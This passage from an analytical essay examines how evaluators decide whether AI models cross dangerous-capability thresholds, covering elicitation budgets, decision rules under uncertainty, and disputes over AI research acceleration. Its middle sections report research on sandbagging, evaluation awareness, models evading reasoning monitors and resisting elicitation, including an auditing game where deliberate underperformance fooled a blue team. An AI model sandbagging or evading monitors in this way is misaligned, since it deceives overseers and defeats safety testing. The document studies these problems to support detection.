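which is the recent gain converted into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and treated a value below 1 as a plateau. This means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success in the last doubling still counts as a plateau and two do not. With FrontierMath's 12 problems, a single late success gives a value of 5.5. By this measure, all ten models tested on AISI's cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

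A plateau in performance may be caused by the test set-up rather than the model. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro, at least 92% of unsolved runs ended with tokens left over because the model had started repeating similar answers. A larger token budget wouldn't have helped those runs, but a fresh start or a different scaffold might have. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would set by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as the budget grows.

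Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at very small budgets per attempt because almost no attempts succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens mainly prolong runs that will fail anyway. Suppose ten runs at $2 each give one success, ten at $5 give four, and ten at $10 give five. The cost per success is then $20, $12.50 and $20. A criminal gang would probably choose the $5 budget because each success costs least. A tester who stops there would report a 40% success rate, but the model can reach 50%, and an intelligence agency would be willing to pay the extra $7.50 per success to get that higher rate.

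The remaining approach is to match the resources of a plausible attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, quotes one developer's rule that elicitation resources "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors" in the relevant threat models. The reviewers gave the developer 75% on this point and asked for more detail about what those resources are and how much computing goes into fine-tuning. Of all these rules, this one fits the definition of the gap most closely, because it begins by choosing r. It also requires testers to guess the attacker's resources and, if their own are smaller, to extend the curve beyond their data.

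### The objection from unlimited elicitation

A sceptic could reply that if testers must always consider what more effort might achieve, every model crosses every threshold. METR's review mentions AlphaCode, an early coding model whose accuracy rose from almost zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Experts could also guide a weak model through a task step by step while doing most of the thinking themselves. With no limit on resources, a threshold would no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones.

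The objection holds for thresholds that set no limit on cost, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research caps it at five times the cost of the human staff. A million attempts at each task would exceed that cap even if one of them worked.

METR's review also describes a spending limit based on the cost of human labor. Let s_A(x) be the model's score when someone spends x on it, and s_H(x) the score a person would achieve for the same money. The expenditure horizon is the largest x at which the model still does at least as well as the person. Beyond that point, a buyer would do better to hire someone. If a cybersecurity expert charges $100 an hour, an eight-hour task costs $800. That is about 80 times the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs, so AISI's large budgets are modest by this standard.

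The cost of hiring a human is a less suitable limit on elicitation spending for misuse, because a terrorist may be unable to find a willing expert at any price. The limit then depends on how much the terrorist can spend on the model, and people will disagree about that sum. Evaluators can also reach different conclusions about the same model and test results, depending on whether the threshold was written for amateurs or for foreign governments. Both conclusions can be correct, so a forecast has to name the actor before anyone can check it.

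### Crossings after release

A model can cross a threshold after its release without any change to its weights. New scaffolds and prompting methods add ways to use it, and falling prices let the same money buy more tokens, so the set E(r) grows over time. The best achievable score can therefore rise but not fall, as long as the weights and the old tools remain available. This means a correct finding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold can become outdated, but a correct finding that it has crossed can't.

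Suppose an attacker can afford 2.5 million tokens per task, and a model's horizon rises with the budget as in AISI's figures. At this budget the model's horizon is 2 hours, and the threshold is 8 hours. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the attacker could afford 21 million tokens after 11 months, and the model would cross the threshold. This is probably too fast for a single set of weights, because part of the price fall comes from newer models that do the same work more cheaply. If prices fell threefold a year, the model would cross the threshold after about 23 months. A new scaffold that needs far fewer tokens could push the model across the threshold as soon as someone published it.

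Redwood Research recommends that developers repeat their evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. If a repeat evaluation gives a worse result and the model is secure on the developer's own servers, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access. Nobody can recall weights once they are public, so before release a developer has to allow for methods that don't exist yet. AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could help with this, since what a model does today with unusual elicitation effort may indicate what later models will do routinely.

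A verdict therefore needs a date as well as a budget. "The model's horizon is below 8 hours" is incomplete, but a tester could defend "as of 1 July, with up to $10 a task and publicly available scaffolds, this checkpoint's horizon was below 8 hours". Forecasts need a date too, because a model that hasn't crossed a threshold by its release could still cross it within the next two years. Checking for that would mean retesting an old model with new tools after most testers have moved on to its successors.

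## Sandbagging and the limits of detecting it

A model may also fail a test because it is sandbagging, which means underperforming to hide its capability. Sandbagging always lowers the score, whereas chance can move it either way and leaked answers raise it. The effect may also be largest on tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model gains nothing by hiding its skill at grammar but might avoid retraining or tighter safeguards by hiding its skill at cyberattacks. Testers therefore can't measure the error on harmless tasks and apply the same correction to dangerous ones.

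Like other systematic errors, sandbagging doesn't average out with more testing, and a longer test can help the model hide its ability. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate, and a model that could solve 80% of the tasks deliberately aims for 45%. It is much less likely to reach 50% by accident on 400 tasks than on 40, so the longer test makes testers more confident in the wrong conclusion that the model is below the threshold. The size of the error depends on the threshold as well as the model's ability. A model that could solve 95% of the tasks and also aimed for 45% would hide 50 points instead of 35.

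### Concealment, trained underperformance and refusal

In strategic concealment, a model underperforms to achieve a goal, such as its own release. Training can produce the same low scores even when the model has no such goal. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that a developer may try to remove dangerous knowledge but only suppress it, or may train a model to stop refusing requests but find that it still answers them poorly. A malicious developer could also train a model to deliberately fail dangerous-capability tests.

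An ordinary refusal is usually visible in the transcript, but hidden underperformance looks like inability. What testers should do next depends on the cause of the underperformance, because a trained habit stays the same when they change their methods, while a model that underperforms strategically may adapt.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may say so in its reasoning, or researchers may find signs of it only in the model's internal activity. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

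To sandbag strategically in a test, a model needs some recognition that it is being tested, but models that recognise a test don't always sandbag. The law school questions in Ku's study clearly looked like a test, and the strongest models still got nearly all of them right. In one of Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5.1 spent many months of simulated time talking to a user who had become heavily dependent on it. Its internal activity suggested that it saw the conversation as a graded exercise, though it didn't say so, and it still handled the user well. A model can also underperform in a test without recognising it, if training has made poor answers a habit.

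A model's awareness that it is being tested can still change its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts that Claude Mythos 5.2 saw the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The audits also examined the model's conduct, not its capabilities, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a capability score.

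In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of attempts, down from 34%, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 53%, down from 57%. The result is tentative, but it shows how awareness of a test could lower a score without the model hiding any ability. If a grader mistakes cheating for success, a model that cheats less when it recognises a test will score lower.

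### The auditing game

Researchers can't easily check a method for detecting sandbagging on ordinary models, because they don't know which ones are sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI published an experiment in which a red team prepared five models and knew which two underperformed on at least one test. A blue team of three or four people had to find those two. A model counted as a sandbagger if it scored at least 10 percentage points below its actual ability on some test. The red team had a secret way to switch off the underperformance, so it could measure this gap for each model.

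The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought it was, at the end of each phase, that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
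| Oak | Sandbagged on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its exact percentages mean little, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for an honest model, and the team probably exaggerated to meet those thresholds. Still, after the first phase it recommended Cedar as the only model fit for release.

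The blue team was misled by the transcripts because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of an honest, weaker model, while the red team had given some of the honest models odd habits. Maple sometimes switched languages as it reasoned, and Baobab overused double negatives. An AI system helping to read the transcripts also flagged Baobab's score of almost exactly 50% on a science test as suspicious. Yew was a copy of the weak model the blue team was using as its trusted comparison, altered only to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it mistook Yew's ordinary weakness for concealment.

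Changing the prompts didn't separate the sandbagging models from the honest ones either. Some honest models improved more than Cedar, sometimes in response to irrelevant prompts. The most promising method of the first phase was a linear probe, a simple classifier that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It gave raised readings for Cedar on many tests, but it also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

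### Training on one correct example

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single correct solution to a task from the test in question. This fully restored Cedar's hidden performance and showed that it had been sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking test. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

But Oak had been hiding only 13 points, so most of the gain must have come from something else. Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. The method also tends to produce large gains, because the blue team kept the training stage with the highest score.

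A real jump after such training proves that the first score understated what the model could do, but it doesn't prove concealment. Suppose 5% of models sandbag on a test, and training raises the score by 10 points or more for 95% of sandbaggers and 25% of honest models. A model that shows that jump then has only a 17% chance of being a sandbagger.

Even the claim about the first score requires checking that the training didn't give away the answers. In one of the tests, models played tic-tac-toe against an opponent that always played the same way. After training on one winning game, most models scored close to 100%, since they could repeat the moves.

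If the threshold is 50% and a model scores 42% before training and 56% afterwards, it has crossed the threshold for anyone able to do the same training, whatever the reason for the rise. But the reason affects how far the model's other results can be trusted. If the model was concealing its ability, its low scores on tests for which nobody has a correct example become doubtful too. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the experiment, adds that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour.

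### How far the game's results apply

The game involved one blue team and five models, or ten counting a practice round, which is too few to estimate detection rates reliably. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at most one of the five models right about a fifth of the time. In the practice round, which used simpler models without decoy habits, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and made no false accusations.

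Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. The red team trained them directly to underperform, so they did not have to work out when to hold back. A model that sandbags on its own initiative might have to reason about this in text that testers can read, which would make it easier to catch, but its underperformance might be harder to remove. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models may resist training meant to bring out their abilities.

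The training method also needs a correct example from the right test. Training Cedar on one test improved its results on most of the others, but Oak underperformed on only one test, and training it on examples from other tests had almost no effect. A developer can easily find a correct answer to a science question, but there may be no agreed example of perfect work for open-ended research. The AI Security Institute notes that outside evaluators often can't train the model at all.

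### Why behaviour alone can't rule out concealment

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that some sandbagging can't be detected, even in principle, by anyone who sees only a model's replies. The argument starts by defining P(s) as what a model perceives of an input s. If two inputs have the same P(s), the model can't tell them apart, so it must answer them in the same way.

Take a weak model C that answers f(P_C(s)), where f turns its perceptions into replies. Suppose a stronger model B can tell apart every pair of inputs that C can. B can then discard its extra distinctions, which means that there is a function h with

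P_C(s) = h(P_B(s))

If B answers f(h(P_B(s))), its replies match C's for every input, so an evaluator that sees only replies can't tell B from C, no matter how many questions it asks or how hard they are.

This is close to common sense, since two systems that always behave identically can't be told apart by their behaviour. Mahran's less obvious result concerns a test that sends a model an input and accepts any reply the evaluator can't distinguish from that input. If the evaluator tries every input, a model that perceives less than the evaluator will fail on at least one, while a model that perceives more can pass on all of them by imitating a model that perceives exactly as much as the evaluator. Anyone who treats failure as a sign of concealment will therefore accuse every honest weak model and miss every such imitator. The auditing game had a similar pattern for other reasons, with 95%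 suspicion for the harmless Yew and 25% for Cedar.

The proof assumes that the imitation is exact, that the model carries no memory from one question to the next, and that the same input always gets the same reply. (Mahran treats any random choice as part of the input.) The proof shows that a suitable rule for replying exists, but not that a real model could compute it or would use it. An imperfect imitator may give a reply that model C would not, but that shows only that the model being tested isn't model C, and it could still be some other honest model.

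The result doesn't cover training a model or adding random noise to its weights, because both change the model. Noise sometimes disrupts the underperformance before it damages the skill, so a sandbagging model's score can rise. When Taylor and colleagues tried this after the game, the best score with noise averaged 9% above normal on tasks where a model was sandbagging. But it also averaged 4% above normal on tasks where the model wasn't, and the difference was too inconsistent to rely on. Looking inside the model is another way around the limit, but a probe that finds nothing may be unable to detect the relevant distinction.

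A developer who claims, based only on a model's behaviour, that it lacks the ability a threshold describes has to assume that the model did not deliberately underperform.

### A statistical test for holding back

A sandbagging model may leave a pattern in its scores unless it is a perfect imitator. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that completes 50 tasks and receives 0 to 90 points, which it values, for how dangerous each response is. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluator shuts it down or retrains it. Otherwise it continues without restriction for another T′ steps and can take its favourite, most dangerous action every time. If that action earns μ points on average, passing the evaluation is worth T′μ to the agent, so a rational agent will often choose less dangerous actions during the test to protect its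 later reward.

The proposed test compares two explanations of the sequence of scores r:

f₁(r) / f₀(r)

Here f₁ is the probability of that sequence from an agent that really is weak, and f₀ is its probability from an agent that sandbags optimally. A high ratio f₁/f₀ suggests that the agent is weak, and a low ratio suggests that it is sandbagging.

In simulations with a limit of 500 points, the test separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly. A sandbagger can take some dangerous actions under that limit before it becomes cautious, and a weak agent rarely produces that pattern. With a limit of 100 points, which allows at most one of the most dangerous responses, the test was almost useless once T′ reached 100 steps. The sandbagger then had to behave much like the weak agent from early on, which is again Mahran's problem of imitation.

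The test depends on the strong assumptions that the agent knows the limit and calculates its best strategy, and that the evaluator knows how likely each score is under both explanations. The honest agent in the simulations was extremely weak, so the results don't show whether the test could identify an honest agent that was moderately capable. Dyer and colleagues accept that an agent aware of the test might sandbag differently to avoid it. They suggest keeping the agent from knowing how strict the limit is, but this is difficult when developers publish their thresholds and models can learn about them from the internet.

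### The evidence from released models

To check Claude Mythos 5.1 for sandbagging, Anthropic had another model rate 500 randomly chosen transcripts from the automated biology tests and 300 from the cyber tests. None scored above 1 out of 10 for signs of sandbagging. The strangest transcript ended in gibberish after a badly formatted tool request, but this didn't look deliberate. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found no sandbagging.

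The test scores are further evidence that sandbagging is rare at present. Mythos 5.1 scored above Anthropic's thresholds on the long virology tasks and the image questions, so any attempt to look harmless on those tests failed. It could still be hiding enough ability to stay below a higher threshold, but that would take a more selective strategy. Taylor and colleagues thought models of late 2025 probably could not sandbag without some risk of detection unless trained to, though they gave no strong assurance of this.

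Some evidence also suggests that models can hide things when told to. In an experiment that Mahran cites, researchers instructed models to sandbag while another model monitored their reasoning. Of the attempts that lowered the score, the monitor missed 2–6% when the models hadn't been told about the monitor and 16–36% when they had. Mythos 5.1 is also better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what appears in its reasoning. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor that couldn't see its reasoning let it complete a harmful side task without suspicion in only about a quarter of attempts, even with the most effective instructions Anthropic could find. These results show that models can deceive when instructed to, but they don't show that models tend to do so unprompted.

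Anthropic's audit found no sandbagging, but this is reassuring only to the extent that the audit would have caught it. If the rating model recognised every case, the result would put the rate of sandbagging below about 0.6% in the biology transcripts and 1% in the cyber ones, with 95% confidence. However, Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight", and it relied on reading transcripts, the method that failed to expose Cedar.

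Reading more transcripts of the same kind would help little if the concealment leaves no trace in them. Training the model on a correct example of the dangerous task would be a stronger check, if the developer has one.

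## How developers and evaluators decide when the evidence is unclear

A developer has to decide how to handle a new model even when nobody can tell whether it has crossed a threshold. The developer can add the safeguards required at that threshold or proceed without them. Either choice gives the model an official status, which outsiders often take as a finding about what the model can do.

### The cost of each mistake

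The developer can be wrong in two ways. It can apply safeguards to a model that hasn't crossed the threshold, which costs money, delays the release and blocks some harmless requests. Call that cost C1. Or it can leave the safeguards off a model that has crossed, at a cost of C2. Both are extra costs compared with making the right choice. If p is the probability that the model has crossed, applying the safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and going without them has an expected cost of p × C2. The safeguards are the better choice when

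p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

which rearranges to

p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If missing a crossing is nine times as bad as applying safeguards needlessly, the developer should apply them whenever the probability of a crossing is above 10%. The cutoff is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad.

In the invented example from the start, a model solved 39 out of 50 tasks when the pass mark was 40. If every success rate was equally plausible before the test, there is a 31% chance that the model's true rate is 80% or more. With a bar of 10% for applying the stronger safeguards, the developer was right to use them, even though the model had probably not crossed the threshold. The developer should also use them for any other score of 37 or more, but a score of 36 falls below the bar because it leaves only a 7% chance of a crossing.

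C2 depends on how well the safeguards work. Suppose they cost $10 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm from a model that has crossed the threshold. C1 is then $10 million, and C2 is $90 million, which is the harm minus the money saved by skipping the safeguards. The bar is 10%. If the safeguards would prevent only half of that harm, C2 falls to $40 million and the bar rises to 20%. Weak safeguards are therefore harder to justify when there is little evidence, which is a problem when the danger is new and nobody has good safeguards yet.

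Outsiders usually can't tell which standard a developer is using. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the safety policies of 12 companies, and every one got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision.

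### Models that developers treated as having crossed

Precautionary treatment means applying a threshold's safeguards because the developer can't rule out that a model has crossed it. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, for its threshold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one trial, small groups of people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using the model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. In the model's system card, Anthropic treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and 5 or more as a significant one. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out a crossing. It applied the stronger safeguards and said that it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold.

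In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry. Under its policy, this means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do so. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. It again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out.

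The cases from later in 2026 follow the same pattern at higher levels of ability. Anthropic concluded only that Claude Mythos 5.1 "may cross" its biology threshold, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, one level above High. By September OpenAI was preparing a broad release, but only a limited group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. Limiting access in this way lowers C1 because most customers still get a useful product, which makes precaution easier to justify.

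In all of these cases the developer acted because it lacked good evidence that the model was below the threshold. Suppose a developer applies safeguards to any model with at least a 10% chance of having crossed, and it releases ten models that each have a 20% chance. It should apply the safeguards to all ten, although on average only two will have crossed. An outsider who counts every model treated as crossed as having actually crossed will be wrong about eight of the ten on average, even though the developer made the right decision each time.

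### A crossing that was plausible but not official

Developers don't always take precautions when they cannot rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic has handled its threshold for automated AI research differently from thresholds where developers took precautions, although the evidence about it is at least as unclear.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it expected future models to come close to its threshold for AI research at the time, so it promised to write reports on the risk of sabotage by later models, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). In a report the following February, it concluded that the risks from automated research were very low. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR said that the staff survey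 was too small and its questions too coarse, and that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before it could replace researchers entirely. In a later version of the review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but still found the evidence inadequate to establish this.

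By August the threshold had its present form, and Anthropic's next risk report covered both ways of meeting it. The first is for models to replace the whole research staff. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes CoBench, a test in which models try to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company's strongest model, the unreleased Model 2, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%, so the verdict that models had not met this condition had a margin of about 22 points.

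The second way is for AI progress to reach twice its normal rate, and this judgment was much closer. Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A private version of the report was more equivocal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

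Anthropic treated a model that "may cross" the biology threshold as though it had, but when it thought a crossing plausible in AI research, it reported that the model was below the threshold. Both choices can follow from the same decision rule, but only if how bad a missed crossing is, relative to needless safeguards, differs between the two areas. A developer that thinks there is a 40% chance of a crossing and still doesn't act is behaving as if a miss were at most 1.5 times as bad as needless safeguards. Anthropic has a reason to consider a miss less serious in AI research, since its report describes the doubling of progress as a "potential early warning" and not as evidence that the danger has arrived. The safeguards are also demanding, since they include ambitious security research and the use of AI to analyse logs of all critical development work, which a company can't set up in a week.

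### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had unusually good access to the evidence on this threshold. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

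Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before.

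| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions about the difficulty of tasks | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval in the first row covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models, which also mattered. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fit the data about as well as its own. It gave two explanations for the lower figure in the third row: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later growth look too fast, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks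 than its competitors' models.

The baseline is also uncertain. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, while METR used a period that included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. If the proper baseline were 20% faster than METR's, an estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

The threshold also requires that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason for the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. That is enough to meet the policy's wording. It would not be enough if the threshold were read as requiring AI alone to double the pace, because 80% of the extra 0.9 would bring the pace to only about 1.7 times its earlier level.

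Researchers' own impressions don't settle the matter. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that such a figure is compatible with progress only doubling. Better algorithms are one source of progress, alongside bigger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power doesn't grow any faster, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because ideas get harder to find. The calculation makes the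 figure of 12 less implausible, but it assumes that progress has doubled, so it can't show that it has.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR said readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Publishing everything would let others check that judgement but might not produce agreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain.

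Informed people reached different conclusions about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. According to Anthropic's August report, the company was still below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, read only the redacted public version and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

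A forecast of the same quantity is just as hard to judge. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR would not have been surprised by 1.3, the top of his range, although its central estimate makes his forecast look clearly wrong.

### Early warnings, upper limits and panels

Some developers set an alert level below the capability threshold to have time to prepare. Google DeepMind did this for cyberattacks, and in 2025 its Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level. The company did not find that the model had reached the threshold itself, but thought a revised version might within months, and sped up its work on safeguards.

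Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple model of why the margin helps. They place dangerous abilities on a single scale and assume that tests can miss an ability but never exaggerate one. If the threshold is at y* and the model's true level is y, the chance that the tests reveal the crossing is

1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y* to y

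where r(u) is how sensitive the tests are at level u. At the moment of crossing, y equals y* and the chance is zero. If r is constant at 0.3 per point, the chance is 78% once the model is five points past the threshold and 95% at ten points. An alert level ten points lower would therefore have a 95% chance of having gone off by the time the model reached the threshold.

An alert level below the threshold gives early warning only if progress is gradual. A new model that gains 20 points at once may pass both levels together. An alert level is also a threshold, so it has the same measurement problems. For example, Anthropic's doubling of progress is meant to be an early warning, but METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether it had been reached.

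A developer could also apply safeguards whenever the upper end of the confidence interval reaches the threshold. METR's interval for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so this rule would require safeguards for any threshold up to 66 hours. The rule gives developers a reason to test thoroughly. If a model solves 17 of 40 tasks and the threshold is 50%, the upper end is 58% and the safeguards apply. If it solves 170 of 400, the same share, the upper end is 47% and they don't.

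Using the upper end of a 95% interval makes sense if missing a crossed threshold is about 39 times as bad as applying needless safeguards, because only 2.5% of the probability normally lies above that end. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the developer should use the upper end of an 80% interval. Both intervals have to include systematic errors, which most published intervals leave out.

When no interval is credible, a panel of experts can estimate the probability directly, but the outcome can depend on how the panel combines its members' estimates. If five experts give 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 60%, the median is 15% and the mean is 26%. A developer whose bar for applying the safeguards is 20% would apply them if it used the mean but not the median. Agreement among the experts is also weaker evidence if they have all seen the same redacted report.

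### Guard bands and a third verdict

Factories and laboratories have long had to decide whether an object meets a limit when their instruments are imprecise. The standard guidance is JCGM 106, which an international committee on measurement published in 2012. It describes a guard band, a margin between the legal or contractual limit and the reading at which someone acts. In one of its examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

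The band goes on whichever side of the limit prevents the worse mistake. The police put it above the limit to avoid penalizing drivers who were within it. A buyer of aircraft bolts would put it inside the permitted range to reject doubtful bolts. A band on both sides allows three verdicts: crossed, not crossed and undetermined.

In the invented test with 50 tasks and a threshold of 80%, the score of a model exactly at the threshold has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. A common choice for the band is two standard errors, or 11.3 points, on either side of the threshold. The verdict is then "crossed" at 91.3% or above and "not crossed" at 68.7% or below. The table combines this band with the earlier decision rule, using a bar of 10%.

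| Tasks solved out of 50 | Verdict | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 34 or fewer | not crossed | no |
| 35–36 | undetermined | no |
| 37–45 | undetermined | yes |
| 46 or more | crossed | yes |

The developer applies the safeguards to the model that solved 39 tasks, even though it remains undetermined whether that model crossed the threshold. Deciding whether to apply safeguards is separate from judging whether a model crossed, so the developer can change either one without changing the other. If a missed crossing came to seem more harmful, for example, the developer might apply the safeguards starting at 35 solved tasks without having learned anything new about any model.

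These bands cover only random error. If testers think better elicitation could raise the score by up to five points, they should lower the limit for "not crossed" by the same amount, to 31 tasks. They can leave the limit for "crossed" where it is, unless they suspect leaked answers or some other fault that inflates scores.

Critics could fairly object that the third verdict, undetermined, will be very common. A model that can solve 84% of such tasks in the long run has crossed the threshold, but it would score 46 or more only 8% of the time, and nearly all its other results would be undetermined. Using 500 tasks would shrink the undetermined range from about 23 percentage points to 7. Anthropic can't enlarge the sample in this way for the pace of AI research, because it has only one history of progress to measure. The threshold of 2 is well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the verdict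 on that evidence would also be undetermined.

### When the decision is the only public record

Treating a model as having crossed a threshold is a decision about risk, and it can't be used as the outcome of a forecast. The decision depends on its consequences as well as the model's capability, so two developers with identical models and identical evidence could decide differently. It can also be stricter or looser than the written threshold. Mowshowitz expects a leading developer to change its threshold, or find another way around it, if a model crosses in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a plainly dangerous model had crossed even when it technically hadn't.

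The main objection is that, in practice, the public often sees only the decision. It has a date, and it comes from the people with the most evidence, who have little reason to make it carelessly because it burdens them. If forecasts could be judged only by a finding that a model had crossed the threshold, a developer could keep its forecasters from ever being judged wrong by never making such a finding. Formal findings may also be getting rarer. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic's policy since February has put less weight on deciding whether thresholds have been crossed and more on assessing overall risk.

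A developer's decision to apply safeguards is evidence that its model has crossed a capability threshold, but the evidence is weaker if the developer often applies them to models that haven't. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having crossed, and the developer would apply safeguards to 90% of models that have crossed and 30% of those that haven't. After the developer announces safeguards, the estimated chance of a crossing rises to 25%. If the developer would apply them to only 2% of models that haven't crossed, the estimate rises to 83%. Developers could make their decisions far more informative by publishing the probability they assigned to a crossing and the probability at which they apply safeguards.

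Someone who wants an outcome that is easy to judge can forecast the developer's decision, for example by giving a 60% chance that OpenAI will treat its next model as Critical for cyberattacks. An announcement would then settle the question. But the forecast would be partly about how cautious OpenAI is, and a forecaster inside the company could help make it come true.

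## Scoring a forecast against an uncertain outcome

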